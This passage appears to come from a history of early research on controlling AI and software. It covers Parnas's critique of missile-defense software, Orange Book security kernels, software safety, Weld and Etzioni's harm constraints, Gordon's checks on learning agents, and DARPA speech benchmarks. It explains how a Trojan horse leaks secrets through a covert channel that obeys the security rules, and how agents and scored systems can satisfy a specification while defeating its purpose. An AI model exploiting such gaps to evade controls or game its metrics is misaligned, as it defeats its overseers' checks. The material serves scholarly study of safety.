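His argument begins with how software differs from other engineered products. If a beam bends slightly under ten tons and slightly more under twelve, an engineer can predict how it will behave under eleven, because its behavior changes smoothly with the load. One different digit can send a program down another path, so a successful test reveals little about similar cases. Computer circuits also have a vast number of possible states, but they consist of many copies of small parts that engineers can test completely. Software lacks this repetition. Just 60 independent yes-or-no conditions in a program produce more than a billion billion combinations, and testing a million of them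 a second would take over 36,000 years.

Parnas argued that programmers could not rely on their usual trial and error when writing software for a missile defense. Programmers normally expect a new program to contain mistakes, so they test it and release it once they are finding errors slowly enough to satisfy management. They then fix the errors that users report.

The system's developers would not know what it had to do. Software that recognizes targets relies on assumptions about how the targets look and move, but the Soviet Union could change its warheads and decoys on the day of the battle. The radar in DARPA's 1983 plan had failed because of such assumptions when it lost track of four aircraft that suddenly split up. No one could predict which sensors, computers and communication links would survive, or how much work the remaining computers would have to do.

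The missile-defense office was still working out the requirements. In December 1984, it hired ten contractors to define possible systems and identify the basic requirements for their sensors, weapons and communications, according to a program document from the Reagan Library (2025). The office called this competition the "Horserace" because it wanted results quickly. Parnas resigned about six months later.

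Requirements can be hard to establish even without an enemy. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked Parnas to build a second version of an existing program to test the methods that academics recommended. They expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still going in 1985. It proved that engineers can write complete and precise requirements for military software, but deciding what those requirements should be was difficult. Parnas found that people often cannot make these decisions until they can "play with the system", unless they have built something similar before. The naval officers who tried out unfinished software at Pearl Harbor found out what they wanted in this way, but nobody could try out software in a nuclear war to learn what it needed to do.

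For the same reason, nobody could test the system realistically. Crews test military aircraft software in flight, under conditions close to battle, and it still goes wrong in combat. Peace Magazine's *Star Wars* cites an estimate by James Fletcher, who led the original study of missile defense, that adequate testing would require fifty million debugging runs. If each run simulated half an hour of battle at real speed, one machine would need about 2,850 years, and a thousand machines would need about three. The worse problem is that every run would depend on a guess about how the enemy would attack. The computer scientist Alan Borning, whom the magazine also quotes, wrote that confidence in a complex system requires testing it in actual use.

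There would also be no time to repair the software during a missile war, which might be over in about an hour. Parnas wrote that programmers traveled by helicopter to fix software on Navy ships, and that trucks used to carry computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls.

Engineers can sometimes design software to keep working when parts of a system fail. Parnas had seen this succeed only when experience showed which failures were likely, failures were rare and independent of one another, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline could do no lasting harm. In missile defense, many parts could fail together because an attacker would try to destroy them at once, and missing a deadline could mean missing the missile.

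### Why AI and proof would not help

Parnas admired some AI programs, but he found that the best ones used ordinary scientific methods fitted to a particular problem. They contained no general technique that the missile-defense office could use.

Parnas considered expert systems dangerous. The rules taken from specialists turn out to be inconsistent and incomplete, and the builders add another whenever the program cannot handle a case. This makes the program's behavior hard to predict, and he wrote, "One never knows when the program will fail." He also doubted that anybody could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, which would leave missile defense without specialists to supply the rules.

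Parnas had also noticed that demonstrations could hide such weaknesses. The AI programs he examined closely handled only a few obvious cases. Their developers demonstrated "spectacular behavior" on those cases and left the rest to future researchers, but the improved version often never appeared. His criticism is relevant to DARPA's reliance on demonstrations, though he was criticizing the researchers' own habits and did not mention pressure from a sponsor.

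Proof was the most promising alternative to testing, because a proof covers every case, including those nobody thinks to test. But every proof Parnas had seen concerned a program of well under 500 lines that performed a neat mathematical task. *Star Wars*, a chapter on the professional responsibility of computer scientists, quotes an April 1985 estimate from *Science* that missile defense might need 100 million lines of error-free code, which is 200,000 times the length of a 500-line program. Parnas knew of only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on extremely unrealistic assumptions.

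Even a proof of the whole program would not have been enough. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and missile defense had no specification. Even if someone wrote one, Parnas argued, nobody could prove that a program which satisfied it "would actually do what we expected it to do". For example, if the specification requires the system to fire at every object its sensors classify as a warhead, a program could provably meet it and still use up all its weapons on decoys that the sensors misclassified.

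Wiener had raised this problem of goal specification in 1960, and it now applied to a system that the government was paying people to design. Parnas saw that "automatic programming", in which a computer writes the program from a specification, would not solve it, because people still have to write the specification and they make mistakes in specifications too.

### McCarthy, the Eastport group and the Office of Technology Assessment

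*Statement on SDI* (1985), a draft from the files of John McCarthy, quotes a report in *Science* that Parnas's resignation had revealed a controversy among computer scientists. McCarthy, a founder of AI who worked at Stanford, disagreed with the critics. In a draft letter dated 31 July, McCarthy (1985) accused them of "speaking beyond their competence" to support the campaign against missile defense. The charge does not fit Parnas, who had worked on real-time software for military aircraft for more than eight years.

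McCarthy's technical argument was better. Another of his drafts, *Computing for SDI* (1985), argues that no law of computer science makes it impossible to verify even the most complex programs. This is true, but it does not answer Parnas's point about what we can know, because a program could be correct without anybody being able to establish that it was. In *Video Review*, Bowyer describes a debate at MIT in which Parnas said it was "absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed".

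McCarthy also pointed to the space program, where programming errors had caused far fewer failures than faulty hardware. He concluded that there was plenty of room to spend more time and money on software if missile defense needed it. He recognized that somebody should survey the record first, and found no sign that either side had. The comparison was also too favorable, since space engineers could learn from each flight and had no enemy trying to defeat their software.

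The panel that Parnas left became known as the Eastport Study Group. In December 1985 it reported that the software was feasible, provided the system's designers took it into account from the start. The group criticized the contractors for concentrating on sensors and weapons and treating software as something to add later. It favored a decentralized system whose parts needed little coordination, so that the software would be easier to write and test.

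Such a design would make the software simpler but require more weapons. As a simplified example, suppose 100 missiles are rising and every shot destroys its target. With perfect coordination, 100 shots are enough. If each weapon picks its target at random, many will choose the same ones, and 100 shots will leave about 37 missiles. Reducing that to five takes about 300 shots in total.

This was a constructive answer to part of Parnas's argument, because it meant changing the machine so that people could understand and test it. But it did not solve the problem of unknown requirements. Each part of the system would still have to recognize warheads and decoys it had never encountered, and might do so less well if it shared less information with the others.

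Herbert Lin argued in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985) that reliable software for this purpose might be impossible. He and Parnas criticized the Eastport report in *Science* in 1986, and one of Lin's concerns was deterrence as the system's primary goal. Cohen and Seitz, two members of the Eastport group, replied in *Star Wars Software* that their report dealt only with technical and management matters: "It was not our charter to propose national policy."

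They were right about their charter, but the choice of policy affects the software. A defense meant to protect cities fails if a few warheads get through, while one meant only to make the Soviet Union doubt that a first strike would succeed could let many through and still do its job. Engineers can't decide how reliable the software must be until somebody chooses between these goals. DARPA's 1983 plan also lacked a policy goal at the top of its chain of requirements.

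In *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988), the Office of Technology Assessment, which analyzed technical issues for Congress, found a significant probability that a missile defense would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It also concluded that doubts about the software's dependability might be impossible to resolve. Parnas had made a similar argument three years earlier.

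### What the critics wanted, and where the money went

Most of the critics opposed building the weapons at all. Jonathan Jacky, who wrote a magazine article and a long book chapter on the subject, describes their criticisms in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* (2023) as arguments against developing AI for military weapons. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, called DARPA's land vehicle "a sort of traveling free fire zone" in an essay for Science for the People's *Computing the Future* (1985). CPSR's members asked who would program the rules of engagement for a robot tank, and how it would recognize friendly soldiers or children in its path. CPSR raised these questions as reasons to stop, though they would also have made good research topics.

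Parnas was the critic best placed to ask for research on reliability, but he argued against more funding. Colleagues had told him that the missile-defense program should continue even if the system was impossible, because it would pay for some good research. He replied that the Pentagon already spent far more on software research than anyone could use well. He thought most of the officials who chose projects were neither successful researchers nor experienced system builders, and did not understand what they were buying. He wanted teams of people with both kinds of experience to judge proposals. He objected to who made the funding decisions and did not blame milestones or deadlines.

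The dispute is a poor example of undone science, because these critics did not ask for the missing research and gave DARPA no proposal to fund or reject. CPSR did not think research would make automated decisions safe enough in a nuclear crisis. Asking for a reliability program would have implied that the weapons might be acceptable once the program succeeded. Opponents of industrial chlorine faced a similar choice when they rejected one-by-one testing of chemicals.

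The warnings count against the explanation that AI was too primitive in the 1980s for anyone to think about controlling it. They were early and specific, and they came from people who knew the technology. The false alarms also involved ordinary software, which was dangerous because of what it was connected to.

There is little evidence that the dispute brought new money for research on reliability. In Roland and Shiman's account, concern about Strategic Computing faded as it and the missile-defense program diverged. In 1991, the engineers of the Pilot's Associate were still waiting for a method of verifying their expert systems. Officials connected with missile defense did take the problem seriously. Edward Wegman, who headed the mathematical sciences division at the Office of Naval Research, told *Science* in 1985 that nobody wanted "a few lines of bad code" to set off a nuclear weapon.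 The missile-defense office also paid for a National Test Bed, a network of computers for simulating attacks, but Parnas and Borning did not consider simulated testing a substitute for realistic use.

Computer scientists also debated missile defense in a forum that required no research contract. In August 1985 they were discussing it in RISKS (1985), an electronic forum about the dangers of computer systems. One reader liked the idea of the forum but doubted that anyone had thought it through enough. The moderator replied that he hoped nobody had, because it was a "cooperative venture" that he just happened to be trying to moderate.

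## Control research under other funders in the 1980s and 1990s

Peter Neumann, the moderator of the RISKS forum, worked at SRI International, a research institute in California. In 1973 his group there began designing an operating system and hoped to prove that it would protect secret information. Government agencies responsible for secure computing funded the group's research, and the Air Force funded similar work elsewhere. Defense money supported this kind of control research a decade before Strategic Computing, so military sponsorship alone cannot explain why DARPA's AI program included so little control research.

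Other defense offices later paid for research on software hazards and on AI programs that stay within limits. Japan and Britain also ran large computing programs in the 1980s, which give some idea of what sponsors chose to fund when their aims were mainly civilian.

### The Orange Book

Computer security became a military problem in the 1960s, when computers began to serve many people at once from separate terminals. One user's program now sat in the same memory as another user's data. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the research that resulted. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's classified communications, told a conference that programs "must be considered to be hostile".

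In October 1972 a panel led by the consultant James Anderson reported to the Air Force that no existing computer could safely hold information that some of its users were not cleared to see. The Air Force was losing $100 million a year working around the problem, and every team that had tried to break into an existing system had succeeded. The panel proposed an $8 million research program. It also complained that DARPA's projects in this area pursued problems "interesting (to the principal investigator)" without adding up to a solution. The researchers had considerable freedom, and the customer wanted more work on control and closer direction of it.

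The Air Force's program developed the idea of a security kernel, a small piece of software that every request for data must pass through. Engineers then have to check only the kernel, not the whole operating system. An early kernel that the MITRE Corporation wrote for the Air Force had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions.

Engineers also needed an exact definition of security to check a kernel against. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE supplied one, which in simplified form has two rules. A program working for someone with a secret clearance may not read top-secret files, and a program that can read secret files may not write to files with a lower classification. The second rule guards against a Trojan horse, a program that does something useful while quietly copying secrets to a place where others can read them.

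Bell and LaPadula proved by induction that if a computer starts in a state that is secure in this sense, and each change obeys the rules, it stays secure however long it runs. The kernel has to check only the next change and doesn't need to determine a program's purpose. In principle, it could confine an AI program that nobody fully understood.

But a computer can obey both rules and still leak secrets. Suppose a Trojan horse with access to top-secret files and a program with no clearance can both read the same unclassified file. The computer prevents any program from changing the file while another is reading it. The Trojan horse reads the file to send a 1 and leaves it alone to send a 0. The other program tries to write to the file and records a 1 if the computer blocks the attempt or a 0 if it doesn't. At ten attempts a second and eight binary digits per letter, leaking a page of 4,000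 letters would take about 53 minutes.

Specialists call this a covert channel. It is a problem of goal specification. The military wants secrets to stay secret, but the two rules only approximate that aim, and a hostile program can exploit the difference. Engineers in the 1970s found that they could slow covert channels but not remove them all, and that trying to remove them often made the computer much worse for legitimate users. The rules were also too strict in places. A program that sends documents of every classification to the right printers has to break the rule about writing, so somebody must trust it to break the rule safely.

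This research lost its funding once, in 1976, when money for the Air Force's work suddenly stopped. MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest that Air Force leaders may not have seen why they should solve a problem that the whole Defense Department shared. They mention no upcoming demonstration. Stephen Walker, who had run DARPA's computer security work since 1974, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978 and revived the effort, making verification his main technical priority. DARPA had therefore also funded this kind of research, as computer security.

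The Pentagon's criteria for secure computers, nicknamed the Orange Book, circulated in a final draft in 1983, the year of the Strategic Computing plan. In December 1985 the Department of Defense (1985) made them mandatory for its own evaluations of computers that handled classified information. The criteria sort computers into four divisions, from D, for minimal protection, up to A. Manufacturers who wanted the top rating, A1, had to do the following:

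- State the security policy as a formal model, and prove the model consistent with its axioms.
- Write a formal specification of the parts of the system that enforce the policy, and show by formal and informal arguments that it agrees with the model.
- Map the specification onto the program's source code, by hand if necessary.
- Search for covert channels and estimate how fast each could leak.

The Pentagon did not require a proof that the program itself matched the specification, leaving such proofs to a future class "beyond" A1. Experts using Gypsy, one of the approved verification tools, verified between two and six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such experts. At that rate, one person would need roughly three to eight years to verify 4,000 lines. Deferring these proofs was consistent with Parnas's doubt that anyone could prove a large program correct.

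Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built an important theorem-proving program, called the compromise a "travesty of mathematical proof". They argued that a verified design gives no reason to trust a program until someone shows that the program follows it. Neumann defended the compromise, arguing that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong. He thought the quickest benefit of attempting a proof was finding flaws in the design.

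The Orange Book is good evidence that a sponsor can make control itself the goal. Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor earned the first A1 rating after a very large effort. The tools were slow and often left engineers to do tedious analysis by hand. Like a milestone, A1 was a stated target that outsiders could check, though it had no date.

The arrangement had drawbacks like those of the land vehicle's demonstrations. Toolmakers had to convert approved tools to run on Multics, the evaluators' operating system, just as others were moving to stand-alone machines. Walker complained that the conversions "burned up everybody's energy" without advancing the technology. The government also restricted the tools' export.

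For AI, the main weakness of this work was that the criteria governed only who could read or change information. A computer could have kept a valid A1 rating while running a battle management program that advised an admiral to attack a friendly ship.

### Software hazards

The Navy was funding work on software safety before Strategic Computing began. *Software System Safety* (Layton, 1980) reports on research at the Naval Postgraduate School that the Chief of Naval Research partly funded.

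Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, did much to establish the field with a 1986 survey, "Software Safety: Why, What, and How". She distinguished safety from reliability. A railway signal that keeps failing to red, for example, is unreliable but fairly safe.

The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz had described the opposite case, in which a computer worked reliably and caused an accident. The computer ran a chemical reactor, and its programmers had been told to make it sound an alarm and leave all the controls alone if anything went wrong. One day it detected a low oil level in a gearbox and responded as programmed. It had recently added a catalyst and had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

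Leveson also argued that nobody could guarantee, or even measure, the reliability that the most dangerous uses of software required. If an engineer needed software that failed only once in a thousand years, testers would have to run a thousand copies for a year, under realistic conditions, to see about one failure.

Her preferred remedy was to work backward from possible accidents. An analyst lists the events that must never happen, identifies the combinations of faults and program steps that could cause each one, and blocks those paths. This takes less work than proving the whole program correct, and it exposes wrong instructions as well as code that fails to follow them. The method is harder to apply to an expert system with thousands of interacting rules, because the analyst has to trace how the program could arrive at a particular action.

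In the mid-1980s, a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant supported some of Leveson's work, as did grants cofunded by the University of California and two defense contractors, Hughes Aircraft and TRW. The Defense Department then sponsored her teaching module *Software Safety* (Leveson, 1987) through the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, while Strategic Computing was under way.

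### Weld and Etzioni's "First Law of Robotics"

An AI program that makes its own plans is harder to keep safe than a reactor controller, because its designers do not know beforehand what it will do. Weld and Etzioni (1994) addressed this problem in *The First Law of Robotics*, which they subtitled "a call to arms". The title refers to science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm a human being, even to obey an order.

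Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, AI researchers at the University of Washington, began with two hypothetical failures. A construction robot told to fill a pothole does so but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90 percent deletes irreplaceable documents without backing them up. Both machines follow the instruction but defeat its purpose, an everyday version of the problem that worried Wiener in 1960.

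Weld and Etzioni chose a simple language with two kinds of constraint, dont-disturb and restore, which ordinary planning programs could check quickly. It was less expressive than a utility function, which scores every possible state of the world and can represent any kind of harm and any trade-off. But with a utility function, the agent would have had to look for the best plan instead of an acceptable one, and in the worst case examine every plan.

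A dont-disturb constraint protects a condition, *C*, throughout the plan. If *W*₀ is the world before the agent starts and *W*ⱼ is the world after its *j*th action, then

if *C* is true in *W*₀, it must be true in *W*ⱼ for every *j* from 1 to *n*.

A restore constraint applies only to *Wₙ*, the world when the plan is finished:

if *C* is true in *W*₀, it must be true in *Wₙ*, unless the user's goal requires *C* to be false.

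Dont-disturb and restore constraints both forbid only new damage, so an agent told to keep someone's files private does not have to fix a file that was already public. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every constraint, which means no set of constraints can contradict itself. Dont-disturb constraints override the user's orders, which in turn override restore constraints.

In a version of the disk example with invented numbers, a 1,000-megabyte disk has 940 megabytes in use, and the agent has to get that below 900. The disk holds a 50-megabyte thesis with no backup and a 20-megabyte program that is already on tape. A dont-disturb constraint requires every file to be either on the disk or on tape.

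Without the constraint, the agent could delete the thesis, reach 890 megabytes and stop. With it, the planner tests each action before adding it to the plan. It works out that deleting the thesis is forbidden unless the thesis is on tape. It then has four possible responses:

- Disavow the problem, if the damage was there before the agent started. The thesis still exists, so this does not apply.
- Confront it, if the action is harmful only under some condition. If a cleanup command deleted only unlocked files, for example, the agent could lock the thesis before using it.
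- Evade it, by making something else true that satisfies the constraint. The agent can copy the thesis to tape and then delete it.
- Refuse the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

In this case the agent makes the copy, deletes the thesis and ends with 890 megabytes in use. If the tape drive is broken, it must not delete the thesis. Deleting the program instead would leave 920 megabytes in use, which is still too much, so the agent has to refuse the order.

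The tape drive also illustrates restore constraints. The agent has to mount a tape to make the copy, so if a dont-disturb constraint prohibited mounting tapes, it could never make a backup. A restore constraint lets it mount the tape as long as it dismounts it at the end. The planner first finds a safe plan for the user's goal and then adds actions to clean up. If it cannot achieve some part of the cleanup, it skips that part and continues with the rest.

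Choosing the wrong kind of constraint can therefore be disastrous. If only a restore constraint protected the thesis, the planner could delete it in the first stage, fail to restore it in the second, and continue anyway. The user has to know in advance which kinds of damage are irreversible.

The method also assumes that the agent has complete and correct information, that only the agent changes the world, and that every action has a predictable effect. These assumptions are reasonable for some jobs on a computer, but a battlefield violates all of them. And the agent avoids only the harms that somebody has listed, so in the example it might delete a backed-up program that its user needs in five minutes.

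Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that they had left some problems unsolved. They did not know how to make an agent economical, when its goal unavoidably uses things up, without comparing every plan. They also considered an agent that prevents people from harming themselves, as the other half of Asimov's law requires, but expected users to find it extremely annoying. They also left open how their work related to Leveson's software safety. They cited her survey but were still asking this question eight years after she published it, which suggests that AI researchers and safety engineers had little contact.

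Their acknowledgments list two grants from the Office of Naval Research, three from the NSF and money from a University of Washington research fund. The grants are identified by number, without their terms. But Weld had won young-investigator awards from the NSF in 1989 and the Office of Naval Research in 1990, and Etzioni had won one from the NSF in 1993. Three of the grant numbers match those years. Such awards support promising researchers and largely let them choose their own topics, so they are much closer to Licklider's grants than to the land vehicle's contract.

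### Gordon's learning agents

An agent that learns can change its behavior after its designers have checked it. DARPA's 1983 plan left this problem open for its self-modifying battle management software. Diana Gordon, of the Naval Research Laboratory's AI center in Washington, later studied how to recheck a program each time it learns. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011), which first appeared in 2000, presents this work as an answer to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms.

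Gordon's main example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. One rover collects samples and passes them to the other, which takes them to the lander. Each machine's plan is a finite set of states, such as "collecting" and "delivering", with rules for moving between them. Before the mission, a program called a model checker searches every state the machines can reach and reports any way they could break a constraint. During the mission, the machines adjust their plans to cope with surprises. The checker runs again after each adjustment, and if it finds a violation, the machine has to repair the plan or try a different change.

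She studied two types of constraint. An invariance constraint prohibits something from ever happening, such as the second rover delivering samples while the lander is transmitting to Earth. A response constraint requires that one event always lead to another, so that every delivery, for example, is eventually followed by a transmission.

Checking is slow because the checker has to consider the machines' plans together. Three plans with 45 states each can have up to 91,125 combined states, and five can have more than 184 million. A machine that has to react quickly cannot wait for such a search every time it learns something.

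Gordon's best result was that some kinds of learning need no new check. A plan amounts to a set of permitted action sequences, and it satisfies a constraint if every sequence does. When learning only removes possible moves or narrows the conditions for making them, the checker has already approved every sequence that remains. This is true for a plan of any size. Learning that adds moves can create new sequences, so it needs a new check.

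For those cases, Gordon wrote programs that examine only the part of the plan affected by the change. In one set of experiments with 45-state plans, a full check took an average of 48 minutes, while the fastest new program took six millionths of a second, making it roughly half a billion times faster. But a third of that program's answers were wrong on plans with 25 states, and half were wrong on plans with 45. All of these errors were false alarms, so the agent would reject some harmless changes but would not accept a dangerous one. Because each check was so quick, the agent could try another change.

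The method could not handle constraints with time limits or plans that involve chance, which is a serious gap for military use. For example, a vehicle could stop an hour after its operator's command and still satisfy the constraint that every stop command is eventually followed by a stop. Gordon also left open which constraints would best express Asimov's laws.

The Office of Naval Research funded the work in conjunction with "Semantic Consistency", a Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative. The Pentagon uses these initiatives to support teams of university researchers over several years. Gordon worked for a Navy laboratory, not a company that had to pass a demonstration to keep its contract.

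The Navy had helped pay for two studies of how to control AI programs, one of which dealt directly with goal specification. Military sponsorship therefore did not exclude such research, and some researchers with some freedom to choose their topics took it up. These two papers were selected because they are about control, so they don't show how often researchers with that freedom chose the subject. Most AI researchers with similar grants worked on other things.

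The dates also complicate the comparison with Strategic Computing. Weld and Etzioni wrote that "the time has come" to revisit Asimov's laws because people were beginning to use agents where they could do real damage. This supports the explanation that researchers would take an interest in control only once machines were more capable. But their method did not depend on any great advance in hardware, and they acknowledged that a 1988 Berkeley dissertation had discussed a forerunner of their dont-disturb constraint.

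### Japan's Fifth Generation and Britain's Alvey program

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which DARPA had cited when arguing for Strategic Computing, was a civilian program. Britain launched the Alvey program in 1983, largely in response to the Japanese project. Both were smaller than Strategic Computing.

| Program | Dates | Budget | Main work areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | 1982–1992 | About 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million | Parallel computers for logical inference, logic programming languages, knowledge bases, understanding of human language |
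| Alvey | Launched in 1983 for five years | £350 million: £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry | Chips, software engineering, expert systems and related AI, interfaces between people and machines |

Neither Alvey nor the Fifth Generation project made the control of intelligent machines one of its main areas. Both funded some work on verification. Alvey's software engineering program supported formal methods, which use mathematics to specify software and prove that it has certain properties, and Fifth Generation researchers worked on proving properties of logic programs. None of this was research on goal specification. A small project on that subject may have existed inside a larger one, but it would have been marginal.

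The Japanese and British programs drew on different research communities from DARPA's but ended up with similar priorities. This fits the explanation that few AI researchers of the 1980s were interested in control. It also weakens the idea that military money caused the gap in control research, since a civilian sponsor could leave out the same questions.

The two programs provide less evidence about the effect of milestones, because they also had targets and demonstrations. The Fifth Generation project worked in three stages toward a parallel computer with a specified speed, and showed its progress at international conferences. Alvey funded large demonstrator projects, such as an attempt to build a word processor that took dictation. It was not wholly civilian, since the Ministry of Defence was one of its sponsors. Both governments were mainly trying to help their computer industries compete,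 and errors such as typing the wrong word or giving a clerk bad advice would have seemed more embarrassing than dangerous.

Civilian agencies paid for research on dangerous software when they were responsible for the danger. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had to decide whether plants were safe enough to operate, funded *Software Reliability and Safety in Nuclear Reactor Protection Systems*, a study of the systems that shut a reactor down in an emergency. DARPA usually handed its inventions over to an armed service before anyone had to decide whether they were safe enough to use.

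## Scored tests and contests, from speech recognition to air combat

In the mid-1980s DARPA began to score some of its AI research. It gave several teams the same recordings of speech and compared how many words each team's program got wrong. The method spread from speech to most of AI, and DARPA later ran contests between driverless cars and between programs that fly fighter aircraft. Scored tests have an advantage over the land vehicle's demonstrations because a team cannot pick an easy route. But researchers have little reason to improve anything that DARPA leaves out of the score.

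### Speech targets before the shared test

Speech recognition had a poor reputation when DARPA took it up in 1971. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes a 1969 letter in which John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, compared speech recognition's appeal to funders with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". DARPA responded with a five-year program with numerical targets, drawn up by a study group under Allen Newell. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, a system had to handle about 1,000 words by 1976 with less than 10 percent "semantic error", given cooperative speakers, a quiet room and an artificial grammar.

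A semantic error was a misunderstanding that would make the machine do the wrong thing. If someone asked for "all the papers by Newell" and the machine missed the word "the", it could still fetch the right papers, so the mistake didn't count as a semantic error. DARPA's first numerical target for speech was therefore based on the consequences of mistakes, though only for a machine that looked up documents.

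Carnegie Mellon's Harpy was the most successful system. It recognized connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, according to Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition*. Its builders combined every sentence the grammar allowed into one network of sounds. Harpy searched the network for the path that best matched the recording and dropped unpromising paths along the way. It understood about 95 percent of the test sentences, well within the target.

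DARPA ended its support anyway. Roland and Shiman write that it withdrew in 1976 because progress seemed inadequate, and Heilmeier, the director who demanded measurable results, had already cut the work for missing its benchmarks. Since Harpy had scored well, the score was probably a poor guide to what DARPA wanted. The target allowed an artificial grammar, so Harpy could not handle requests that people phrased freely. It also needed more than a minute of computing for each second of speech. An officer could not have used it to run anything. The researchers had done what the contract asked, but DARPA had specified the wrong goal in it.

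Strategic Computing brought the money back, with new targets in the 1983 plan:

| Fiscal year | Vocabulary and grammar | Speakers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 100 separate words | One known speaker | Severe noise, moderate stress |
| 1988 | 1,000 words, moderate limits on grammar | The system adapts to each speaker | Low noise and stress |
| 1989 | 200 words of connected speech, strict grammar | Anyone | Severe noise, high stress |
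| 1992 | 10,000 words, natural grammar | Anyone | Moderate noise, low stress |

The targets for severe noise were for the Pilot's Associate. Noise in a fighter cockpit can reach 115 decibels, the pilot talks through a mask while pulling several times the force of gravity, and fear changes the voice. The 1,000- and 10,000-word targets were for battle management. As with vision, DARPA set no error rates, although its 1971 targets had included them.

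Eight DARPA speech projects supplied results to Texas Instruments, which assembled the cockpit system, and nine supplied Carnegie Mellon, which assembled the battle management system. Roland and Shiman report that by the end of the program, systems with 10,000-word vocabularies could recognize continuous speech from any speaker, and that results in speech exceeded the plan's numbers.

These systems combined two kinds of statistics. One came from the sounds of English, which DARPA reduced to 48 plus silence. A hidden Markov model estimated from recordings how likely each sound was to produce a given signal. The other came from word order. "Right" and "write" sound identical, so the program can't tell them apart from the signal alone. If "right" follows "turn" 300 times in 1,000 in the training text and "write" follows it once, the program treats "turn right" as 300 times more likely than "turn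 write". Programmers don't have to write a rule for this, and the program improves with more text.

### How the shared test worked

This statistical approach won partly because of how DARPA compared it with its rivals. Koch and Peterson, who interviewed the program managers, trace the method of comparison to Allen Sears of DARPA. In 1985 Sears had only a small budget for speech and wanted to show results quickly. He proposed a competition to transcribe recordings that the competitors had never heard. The winner would get the grant, and everyone would have to explain their methods.

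Charles Wayne, who came to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organized the first competition in 1987. The National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year later, helped prepare the tests and score the results. The procedure went roughly like this:

1. Every team received the same recordings, with correct transcripts, to develop its program on.
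2. The organizers kept back other recordings of the same kind.
3. Each team ran its program on the hidden recordings and handed in the transcripts it produced.
4. The organizers scored all the transcripts by the same rule, and the teams met to compare methods.

Hiding the test recordings was essential because a program could get a perfect score on familiar recordings by storing the transcripts, without being able to recognize anything new. Keeping the test hidden was also the biggest difference from Strategic Computing's public demonstrations, since Martin Marietta's engineers had practiced on the demonstration track.

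The arrangement became known as the common task method. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the modern version, the benchmark, as having four parts: a problem, a dataset split between training and evaluation, a measure of success, and a public ranking. It argues that DARPA's authority and money made this approach the norm in AI.

In 1987 a rule-based speech recognition system from Carnegie Mellon competed against a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. BBN's model won by a small margin, which surprised the experts. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical model won easily. A BBN scientist told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The two rounds of testing settled a dispute that had gone on for years.

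Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Wayne with restarting the field. They believe no other kind of speech program could have won funding in America at the time. One researcher complained that taking part was like being back in first grade.

### Word error rate

The usual score for speech is the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the machine's transcript with the correct one in whatever way gives the fewest differences. It then counts substitutions (*S*), where the machine put one word in place of another, deletions (*D*), where it left a word out, and insertions (*I*), where it added one. If the correct transcript has *N* words, then

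word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

Suppose an officer says "do not fire on the ships north of the island", which is ten words, and three programs transcribe it:

| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| do not fire on ships north of island | Two deletions | 20% |
| do not fire on the chips north of the the island | One substitution, one insertion | 20% |
| do fire on the ships north of the island | One deletion | 10% |

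The third program has the best score, but its output reverses the meaning of the order. Anyone reading the output of the other two would understand what the officer meant. Under the 1971 rule, the first program would have made no error and the third would have failed.

According to Koch and Peterson, the people who ran the competitions accepted that word error rate was crude and ignored meaning, idioms and how important a word was to its sentence. They used it because it was quick, cheap and hard to dispute. It also worked for any subject, whereas somebody scoring semantic errors has to decide what each sentence was for. As long as programs were getting many words wrong, a lower word error rate almost certainly meant a more useful program. It becomes a less reliable guide to usefulness when few errors remain and some of them matter far more than others.

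Word error rate also doesn't measure whether a program can detect that it might be wrong. A transcriber who is unsure of a word can ask the speaker to repeat it. A program that guesses will sometimes be right, while every gap it leaves counts as a deletion error. The score therefore favors guessing, which is the wrong behavior to encourage in a machine that acts on what it hears.

In the early 1990s DARPA used a score that discouraged guessing. Its teams were also building systems that answered spoken questions about airline flights, and for several rounds the scorers counted a wrong answer as twice as bad as no answer. Under this rule, a program that answers all of 100 questions and gets 20 wrong has a weighted error of 2 × 20 = 40. Suppose a second program would give the same answers but withholds its 15 lowest-confidence ones, 10 of which are wrong. It then has 10 wrong answers and 15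 blanks, for a weighted error of 2 × 10 + 15 = 35. The second program scores better, although it answers 75 questions correctly and the first answers 80.

This small change in scoring rewarded a basic form of control, recognizing when to stop and leave the matter to a person. The teams, the sponsor and the kind of test stayed the same, which is good evidence that measurable targets themselves were not to blame, though the choice of targets may have been.

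Test scores don't measure anything the test recordings leave out. Jack Godfrey, a speech researcher, noticed a large gap between how systems did in competitions and how they did on the tasks that government and industry sponsors cared about. Church and Hestness call it "Godfrey's Gap". Companies have also reported that their systems' word error rates on recorded telephone calls were within the range of disagreement between human transcribers. Church and Hestness doubt that this made the machines as good as people, because when two people disagree, both usually have a reasonable case, while computers make mistakes that no person would make.

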